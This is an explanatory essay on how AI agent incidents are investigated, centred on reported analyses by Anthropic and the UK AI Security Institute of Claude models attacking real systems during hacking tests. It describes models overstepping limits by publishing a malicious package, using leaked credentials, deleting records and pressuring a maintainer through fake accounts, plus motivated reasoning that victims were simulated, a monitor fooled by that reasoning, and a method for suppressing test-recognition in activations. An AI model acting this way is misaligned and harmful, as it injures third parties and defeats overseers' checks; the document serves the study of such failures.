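A language model may produce different text when a run is replayed, even if the record of the run is perfect. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

In practice, replaying a run with the same input often gives a different output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this mainly to the same rounding differences that make recomputed activations slightly inexact. These differences vary with the number of requests the server processes together (the batch size), so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave identical results every time, which counts against many engineers' earlier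 explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

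Such differences are mostly harmless in an essay about a physicist, but for an agent, one different word can mean a different command, which returns a different result and leads to a different next step. A single replay that ends differently from the original is therefore weak evidence that an edit caused the change. Canale and Soulis ran their agents at a temperature of 0.7, which deliberately adds randomness, and used only five continuations per action, so one lucky success changes a score by 20 points.

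Making the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size fixes this. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The change also slows the server. In a separate test, answering 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only the server's operator can make the change, so customers who use a model over the internet have to estimate rates from repeated runs.

### When the provider changes the model

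Repeated runs don't help if the model has changed. Canale and Soulis note that models served over the internet change over time, while anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using the same version. Two-thirds of their failed runs came from an open model, and others can repeat those replays as long as they keep its weights. Seyedkazemi Ardebili regards a later rerun on a hosted model as a new experiment, even if the prompt is the same.

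If the provider withdraws the model, an outside investigator still has the transcript. She can check what the agent did and rerun its scaffolding with the recorded responses. But she can't generate new continuations, so she can't test whether an edit would have changed the model's behaviour. She also can't recompute its activations without the weights. She could replay the run with a newer model, which Vispute and Kadam suggest as a way to decide whether an upgrade is safe. But that would show what the new model does with the old evidence, which may have little to do with why the old model failed.

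The developer may be better able than outsiders to replay a failed run. Anthropic, for example, still had the weights of Claude Mythos 5 and could replay the model's malicious upload from the record. Outsiders depend on the developer's cooperation, so Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies that deploy agents keep specific information and give it to investigators on request.

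## Anthropic's analysis of a malicious package upload by Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic used four methods to study a single run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package. It replayed the run with edits, read the model's reasoning, questioned the model and examined its activations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the results and withdraws the explanation the company had published six weeks earlier.

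### What the model did

The model was taking a hacking test in which it had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software, for the fictional company to install. Publishing it took about 1,400 actions, mostly because the model had no email address or phone number to register with. Fifteen real systems then installed the package. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the security company's database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour.

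Anthropic found the run in July 2026, when it reviewed about 141,000 recorded tests after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into a real company's systems. In the same review, Anthropic also found attacks on real systems by Claude Opus 4.7 and by an internal research model. In August, it found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

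### Taking the model at its word

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributed the attacks mainly to the faulty test environment. Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that the model had attacked real systems by mistake. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the model's own aims or judgement.

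The July post already contained some evidence against this reading. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. Anthropic also thought that a human participant who had to go to the same trouble would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test.

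In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning (the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified its actions) and recklessness (it kept pursuing its task even when this could cause harm). Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

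### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic reviewed the reasoning in the transcript to see how the model had interpreted each tool output. The model clearly took the output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and did not address whether it was real or simulated in 27%. When security scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. At action 81, it noticed that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet", but by action 82 it was again fairly confident that the internet was simulated.

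This text alone is still consistent with the July explanation, because an honestly mistaken model might write the same things. The researchers therefore showed each tool output to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. The model could evidently recognise signs of a real system, so something about the context of the run must have led it to read them differently.

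The 79% and the 1% come from slightly different tasks. The researchers asked the copies a direct question, while nobody asked the model anything during the run. This difference matters little, because the model usually took a position anyway. Among the outputs it classified, it called fewer than 2% real.

A more serious difference is that the copies had not read the instructions, which said there was no internet access. Someone who trusts those instructions has good reason to doubt that a realistic website is real, so part of the gap may come from reasonable trust rather than bias. Showing the copies each output together with the original instructions would help separate the two. But trust in the instructions should have weakened as evidence built up over hundreds of actions, and the model's reasoning shows little sign of that. The model also never tested systematically whether the internet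 was real.

### Questioning a paused run

Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points, inserted a message from a human asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and had the model answer. This simulates what would have happened if someone had interrupted the run.

Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, at about action 70, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, although by then the model had seen far more evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic takes the early answers as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful, and the later decline as a sign that the context had biased it.

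The decline was uneven. Software compacted the model's context twice during the run, replacing a long history with a shorter version so that the model could continue. Acknowledgements fell to almost zero after the first compaction and jumped back to about 40% after the second. The answers may therefore depend heavily on what happened to remain in the shortened text.

The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic thinks this suggests that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people. But calling a question private may also hint that there is something to confess, so the model wasn't necessarily more honest in those answers. The model also admitted possible harm slightly less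 often right after dangerous actions (13%) than after others (17%). Anthropic does not consider either effect large.

The model contradicted itself when pressed further. At action 81, the researchers asked how likely the target was to be real, and the model answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. In 56% of all the cases where the model had admitted some possibility of harm, it responded to this challenge by insisting that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7% of those cases.

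Anthropic argues that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. That seems right, but we can't tell from the contradiction which answer to discard, and perhaps neither reflects a stable belief. Anthropic also found that the wording of a question influenced the answer, and that the model often responded differently to "What's going on?" than to a pointed question about whether it was connected to the real internet.

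### Editing the evidence and replaying the run

If the model attacked because it thought it was in a simulation, stronger signs that the environment was real should have made it attack less often. Anthropic tested this by editing the tool outputs in the record and replaying the run for five turns, each with reasoning and an action. Another Claude model generated the tool outputs for the new turns, and a language model graded what happened.

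The replays started either at action 58, when the model was still exploring what it could reach, or at action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing the package. Some edits added signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, and others added signs that it was fake.

At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of replays without signs of a real system and 88% of replays with them. It acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays either way. At action 58, it acted outside the environment in 74% to 89% of replays, and the edits again made no significant difference.

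Macar and colleagues' warning about edits that change nothing applies less here, because Anthropic edited the tool outputs rather than the model's reasoning, and the change in what the model wrote shows that it processed the new evidence.

But the edits may have changed the model's assessment only slightly. A model that writes "this might be real" can still consider that unlikely. At the end of some replays, the researchers asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. It acknowledged that they might in 10% of the unedited replays, 17% of those with signs of a real system and 3% of those with signs of a fake one. The gap between 10% and 17% is within the margin of error. So the replays don't prove that the model would have continued regardless of what it thought about its surroundings.

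In a blunter edit, the researchers added a line to a tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never tried to upload the package by its original route, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Together, the replays suggest that the model held back when it was certain the target was real but went ahead when it was only unsure. This fits recklessness better than an honest mistake, since someone who is unsure whether an attack is real has a reason to find out first.

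### A reminder that wears off

Anthropic suspected that the model continued mainly because it had already started. To test this, the researchers inserted a message near points where the model took harmful actions, reminding it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model never stopped without the reminder, but it stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read. That rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three.

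Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern with Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. The effect may help explain the biased reasoning, because a run of nearly 1,900 actions contains much of the model's own text written as if the attack were acceptable.

The same effect limits what the replays can show. Each one begins with a transcript in which the model has already taken steps towards the attack, so it may partly be continuing those steps. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that its edits and invented tool outputs can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. Both problems affect the edited and unedited replays alike, so they distort comparisons between them less than they distort the individual rates.

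### What the activations added

The replays and questions provide little evidence about whether the model had doubts it never wrote down. Anthropic looked for such doubts with the template lens, which matches activations to words, and with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in sentences.

The researchers applied the template lens to sentences in which the model called its surroundings simulated without expressing doubt. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of the positions in these sentences, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other sentences. The difference is in the expected direction but small.

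The autoencoder results are more striking. At 234 actions, the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description of the activations indicated that something was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did. For example, when the model wrote that it was on a simulated page of the payment service Stripe, the description said that a real Stripe page had loaded.

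This could happen in at least two ways without the model having any hidden doubts. The autoencoder may have recognised a genuine payment page by itself, even if Mythos 5 had not. And "a real page loaded" could mean that the page appeared properly instead of returning an error. A useful check would be to count how often the descriptions call something real when the model is in a simulated environment. If that also happened at about 19% of actions, the signal would not be evidence of hidden doubts.

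Anthropic also ran the autoencoders on 2,430 answers in which the model had said that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 (4%), the autoencoders' descriptions repeatedly mentioned rationalisation, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if, for at least ten tokens, at least three of five repeated descriptions mentioned rationalisation.

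Anthropic offers an innocent explanation for these results. In those answers, the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it probably would have continued with the task afterwards. The description may therefore accurately summarize the visible text and reveal nothing about a hidden motive.

Anthropic considers the activation results inconclusive by themselves and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. Even that may read too much into the 4% figure. The assessment also describes only reading the activations, not intervening on them, so even if the model did have unwritten doubts, we would not know whether they affected its actions.

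### Why Anthropic trusts the model's words most

Anthropic says it trusts the reasoning text and the answers to questions more than the replays or the activations, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. Results from replays and activations are more sensitive to technical details and leave more room for interpretation.

This is surprising at first, because relying on the reasoning text misled the company in July. Anthropic acknowledges that the two methods it trusts most, unlike replays and activations, depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting this honestly. The reasoning text is reliable evidence that the model considered a real attack at action 81 and dismissed the idea at action 82. The edited replays are more direct evidence of whether the stated reason was the one that mattered.

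One of Anthropic's monitoring systems repeated the mistake in the July post. The system uses a language model to read transcripts after a run and flag dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%.

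Most of the percentages also depend on language models that graded the outputs, and Anthropic could not check all of the grades by hand. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between conditions, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient will usually affect both conditions. The absolute figures are less reliable. In the edited replays from action 67, Mythos 5 acted outside the test environment about 45% of the time. In another experiment from the same action, which sampled only one turn, it went ahead about 77% of the time. The two experiments evidently counted different things, so neither figure is simply the probability that the model would attack.

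### A model that stopped once

In July, the internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, seemed to be the reassuring case. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the open internet while searching for it. It spent roughly 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether this internet was real, concluded that it was a sealed replica, and broke into a system belonging to an unrelated company. At action 1,238 it recognised a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped. Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better.

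In replays from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The record correctly shows that it stopped, but it usually would not have stopped at that moment.

The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if it kept continuing for the same reasons, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

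The researchers then edited the record to find out what the rare stops depended on. The model never stopped when they replaced the real company's name with a fictional one or made other details look fake. They also wrote the first words of the model's reasoning themselves. When they wrote that the environment was real, the model stopped every time. It stopped 14% of the time after a neutral opening, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. Recognising a real company therefore made a difference, but the model reliably stopped only when the researchers had written into its reasoning that the environment was real.

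This model also showed bias, though less than Mythos 5. During its long deliberation, it labelled 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real internet, while a separate copy that judged the same items one at a time labelled 66% that way. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so this was not a one-off mistake. Unlike Mythos 5, it conceded at least some bias whenever they asked.

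The model had no way to give up, which may have been part of the problem. When the researchers replayed the run with an instruction that let the model end an impossible task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its own impossible task eight times, but the command didn't work.

### A model that knew its target was real

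Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's system without first convincing itself that the internet was fake. It was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it described the site and its users as real, but it still downloaded user data and deleted records. When the researchers paused the run and asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system.

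The replays tested these two ideas separately:

| Change to the record | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass controls | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Registration record showing a company several years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

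More evidence that the company was real made no difference, which makes sense because the model already accepted that. Evidence that it lacked permission greatly reduced the attacks. The model raised the question of permission by itself in only 1.5% of replays. But when the researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether that covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no such permission.

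If Anthropic had tried only the realism edits on Opus 4.7, it would have found no effect and might have concluded that nothing in the record could have restrained the model. The researchers found the edit that did have an effect by using the model's reasoning and answers to decide what to try.

### Newer models and the search for a cause in training

Anthropic also had newer models continue the recorded runs. At action 67 of the Mythos 5 transcript, Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every replay and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But at the point where the internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead too. These replays show only how a newer model responds to another model's transcript for one turn. Anthropic used full simulations to try to find out whether a newer model would have got into the same situation.

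These experiments don't show where the biased reasoning came from, so Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training data. It found that in about 0.025% of reinforcement-learning episodes, the model had excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its environment was simulated. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was right that it was in a sandbox, since the websites in these tasks were mock-ups. Anthropic suggests that extensive training in simulated environments may bias models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

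This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The behaviour became less common during Mythos 5's training, which we would not expect if training had been rewarding it. Anthropic says it found no single root cause.

Anthropic did find that some training tasks it had left out of the final version of Mythos 5 would probably have helped. These included impossible tasks in which the model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had worried that the omitted tasks made the model lazy, and its staff found the version without them much more usable. To measure their effect, the researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with a broader set of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

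Anthropic now says that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. The comparison is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning in general, but it can't establish that the training would have prevented this upload, just as a drug trial can't establish what caused one patient's recovery.

### METR's independent review

Anthropic designed the tests, graded the answers and wrote the assessment of its own model, so an outside check would be valuable. It has signed an agreement for such a check with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. It runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

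METR does not appear to have published its findings by late November 2026. Its list of updates contained no report on the incidents. However, the list is incomplete, since it also omitted METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an August report on the hacking incident at OpenAI. For that investigation, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The Anthropic agreement allows for a much longer investigation.

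In October, METR published a review of a separate Anthropic report from August. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions.

Outsiders can check some of the analysis before METR reports, because Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript. They can judge whether the model's reasoning about PyPI looks biased and whether Anthropic classified that reasoning fairly. They would need access to the model to rerun the replays, and its weights or Anthropic's help to reproduce the activation results.

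## Rebuilding the UK AI Security Institute incident in simulation

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 also attacked real people during a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. When permitted methods failed, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer recognised the code as malicious, and AISI found no resulting harm.

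This was the worst of several runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. A mistake in some of the instructions had put the intended solution off limits. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of its 10 runs with these instructions. AISI doesn't think the mistake fully explains the behaviour, because the model also went beyond the limits in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

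AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis on 23 October. They had shared findings with each other before then, so their agreement on a point is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

### Editing the model's summary of its run

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the attack depended on this idea and whether the evidence supported it.

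The researchers used compaction to summarise the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary and let Mythos 5 resume from it, as though it had learned the new information earlier. Claude Opus 5 made up the results of Mythos 5's tool calls for up to 50 turns, drawing on the original transcripts where it could, and nothing reached the real internet.

The original summary called real people "personas". The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones in every experiment, so even their baseline was more accurate than the text Mythos 5 had worked from.

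They then prepared 16 further edits. Some corrected the facts, for example by noting that Mythos 5 had found the project through a keyword search and that the match was a coincidence. Others stated outright that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. The researchers ran 25 replays with no edits, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. Separately, they asked the model questions about the maintainer instead of letting it resume.

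### What the model did and what it answered

About four edits were enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 edits in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting both preparations and attempts. By the same arithmetic as for the bank's 25 faultless runs, the true rate could be as low as 89%.

The researchers then added a section telling the model that the accounts belonged to real outsiders, and instructing it not to attack and to undo anything it had already done to them. These instructions stopped Mythos 5 most of the time, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true attack rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

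These results look worse than those from Anthropic's replays of the package upload, where one line in a fresh tool output, stating that a host was on the live internet, was enough to stop Mythos 5 from using its original route. Here the corrections were scattered through a long summary that still listed the attack among the next steps, and an agent normally has good reason to follow its own plan. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on a task usually come from the user or the developer, not from a summary. A model may give such instructions more weight.

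Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three more Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8) often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 was the only model that never attacked. The size of the gap depends on the question, though. When the researchers just asked whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

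The models' answers to direct questions do not establish that they knew they were doing harm when they attacked, because a direct question makes a model consider something it may not have considered while working. Depending on the model, the models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in their reasoning text in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which they attacked. In the rest, they may never have considered the issue. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lack the information about Mythos 5's training needed to test this.

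### Bad reasons for a convenient conclusion

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it usually said no and gave reasons. They listed 15 kinds of reason that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each appeared:

| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of Mythos 5's answers | Why it is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for Claude | 90% | Human programmers who use Claude have such files too |
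| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Many real developers say this publicly |
| The exercise must be solvable | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer is the solution |
| The date is 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |

Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model tested, including less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers also had the models investigate the maintainer over several turns and report back. Mythos 5 never concluded that the maintainer was real, while the other models did in most runs.

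Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because every invalid reason supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since the maintainer was real and a model could only get the answer wrong by giving bad reasons for "simulated". A scenario where the maintainer really is part of the exercise would be a useful comparison, because an unbiased but careless model should then sometimes give bad reasons for thinking the maintainer is real.

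The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is better evidence. In the 25 replays with all 16 edits, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, it said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had learned nothing that justified this. Opus 5, which assessed the tool outputs without seeing Mythos 5's reasoning, judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and evidence for a link in one. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm less often as it worked towards the package upload.

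### One hundred invented exercises

AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July attack was a freak event. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to attack a permitted target. The researchers recorded how far the model went towards attacking a third party, from looking into a possible target to trying to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not going ahead |
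|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
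| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The July attack was evidently not a fluke. The last column also matters, because two models can both score zero for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same inclinations might therefore attack more often. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than its two predecessors.

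The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it reasoned at such length that it reached its context limit before the run ended.

Before release, Anthropic had described Mythos 5's behaviour in its tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In these exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since explained that it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

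In AISI's two experiments, Opus 5 frequently continued the attack when it resumed from the edited summary of the July run, but it tried to deliver malicious code in only 1% of the invented exercises. In the replays, another model had already chosen the victim, created an account and written a plan, whereas in the invented exercises Opus 5 would have had to begin the attack itself. This fits the momentum effect that Anthropic found in its own incidents, so a replay from the middle of an attack is weak evidence of how often a model would start one.

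### Why Anthropic's rates are higher

Anthropic had published its own simulated replication in September. It combined behaviour from the package incident, Anthropic's other incidents and the AISI incident. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

AISI's figures for the same models, 60%, 1% and 0.3%, count only attempts to deliver malicious code. Anthropic counted any of four actions: faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The choice of measure makes a large difference for Opus 4.8, which created a fake identity in 27% of AISI's runs but tried to deliver malicious code in 8%. Its rate in Anthropic's test was 39%.

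The tests also put different pressure on the models. In Anthropic's, the only solution lay outside the stated scope, and the language model running the simulation tried to draw out misbehaviour. Anthropic says its rates are therefore probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. It also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use.

Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the newer Claude models in both tests, so that ranking seems solid. The size of the improvement differed between the tests. Opus 5 misbehaved a little more than a third as often as Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test, but one-sixtieth as often in AISI's.

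Anthropic ran two further simulations. In one, models could complete ordinary programming tasks only by probing or crossing the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The other was a simplified version of the attack in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No released Claude model that Anthropic tested carried out that attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks did so in 38% of runs. This shows that the simulation could produce an attack, which makes the absence of attacks by the released models more informative.

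### Two kinds of awareness

A hacking competition openly tests a model's skill, but the model may also infer two things the researchers would prefer to keep from it. These inferences distort the results in opposite directions.

The model may conclude that its surroundings are simulated, which researchers call simulation awareness. Because an attack on an invented person harms nobody, it may then attack more readily than it would on the real internet, in which case the test overestimates the danger. Alternatively, the model may suspect that someone is checking whether it behaves well, which is a form of evaluation awareness. The test underestimates the danger if this suspicion makes the model behave better than it otherwise would, as it may.

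GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of simulation awareness. In 89% of its runs in the invented exercises, it stated correctly that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and every other model in less than 10%. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate of 32% may therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, so AISI left it out of the main analysis of the July run. AISI does note that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise even if the world was simulated.

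Anthropic's replication has the same problem. In 76% of the runs in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but explained away the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm only when they said, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

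However, Mythos 5 made the same claim in July, when it was false. OpenAI has found statements of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal use of a model, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that readily concludes its surroundings are fake is dangerous when it is mistaken. But its rate of misbehaviour in a simulation still depends on how convincing the simulation is.

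Mythos 5 showed little evaluation awareness, and its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test in only 2% of the invented exercises. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it mentioned alignment in 45% of its answers. The newer Claude models raised the possibility much more often while working and identified the purpose more often when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts from the replays of the July run and got the impression that models which suspected an alignment test generally did not attack. They suggest that this may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did so well.

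A model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down, so the first measure of evaluation awareness may be too low. The second may be too high, because the question can lead the model to work out something it had not considered during the run.

### Did the newer models improve?

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 overstepped. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considers the attack on the maintainer about as serious as the package upload, although Mythos 5 departed somewhat less from its task because it tried permitted methods first. In six of the other eight runs, Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer running the evaluation.

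Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer models attacked far less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI says it can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Both could be true, but they lead to different expectations of how the newer models will behave outside a test.

Anthropic's case for training rests partly on biased-reasoning scores, which run from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Mythos 5 averaged about 4, compared with 1.7 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in its reinforcement learning, and its average fell as training continued. Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning at the time, so it can't have tuned the training to this measure. But these scores also come from simulated scenarios, and training could also make a model better at recognising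 such scenarios.

A rough calculation shows what recognition alone would have to achieve. Suppose a newer model would attack as often as Mythos 5 if it suspected nothing, and never attacks if it recognises the test. If it recognises a share s of the exercises, its attack rate is

60% × (1 − s)

The value of s has to be 98.3% to bring this down to Opus 5's 1%, and 99.5% to bring it down to Mythos 5.1's 0.3%. So recognition can explain the whole drop only if these models recognised nearly every exercise as an alignment test, whether or not they wrote that down, and held back every time they recognised one. It seems more likely that training accounts for at least part of the drop. But if a model recognised half of the exercises and held back in those, its attack rate in the others would be double the published figure.

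Some support comes from a setting with fewer signs of simulation. Opus 5 declined every time in Anthropic's replays of the package incident, where the record it read came from the real internet. But the record described a hacking test, so Opus 5 could still have suspected that someone was watching.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

To separate the two explanations, an investigator would have to remove a model's suspicion, leave the exercise unchanged and measure how much the attack rate rises. Making the exercise more realistic doesn't fully separate them, because it also gives the model better evidence that its victims are real. An investigator with access to the model's activations can try to change the suspicion directly.

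Activations can also show suspicion that the reasoning text omits. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found signs of suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, although the model had written nothing about it.

One way to suppress the suspicion starts like a simple probe, with the difference between the model's average activations on texts that look like tests and on similar texts from ordinary use. The researcher scales this direction v to length 1. For each new activation h, she then computes

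h′ = h − (h · v) v

and lets the model continue with h′ instead of h. With only two numbers, h = (4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8) give h · v = 4, so h′ = (1.6, −1.2). Multiplying h′ by v now gives zero, so nothing is left in that direction. Subtracting a larger multiple of v pushes the model towards treating the situation as ordinary use.

In 2025, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 had often remarked during audits that it seemed to be in a test, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, so the model's good results had depended partly on those representations. In 2026, the same approach made Mythos Preview modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions but had little effect on deception and power-seeking.

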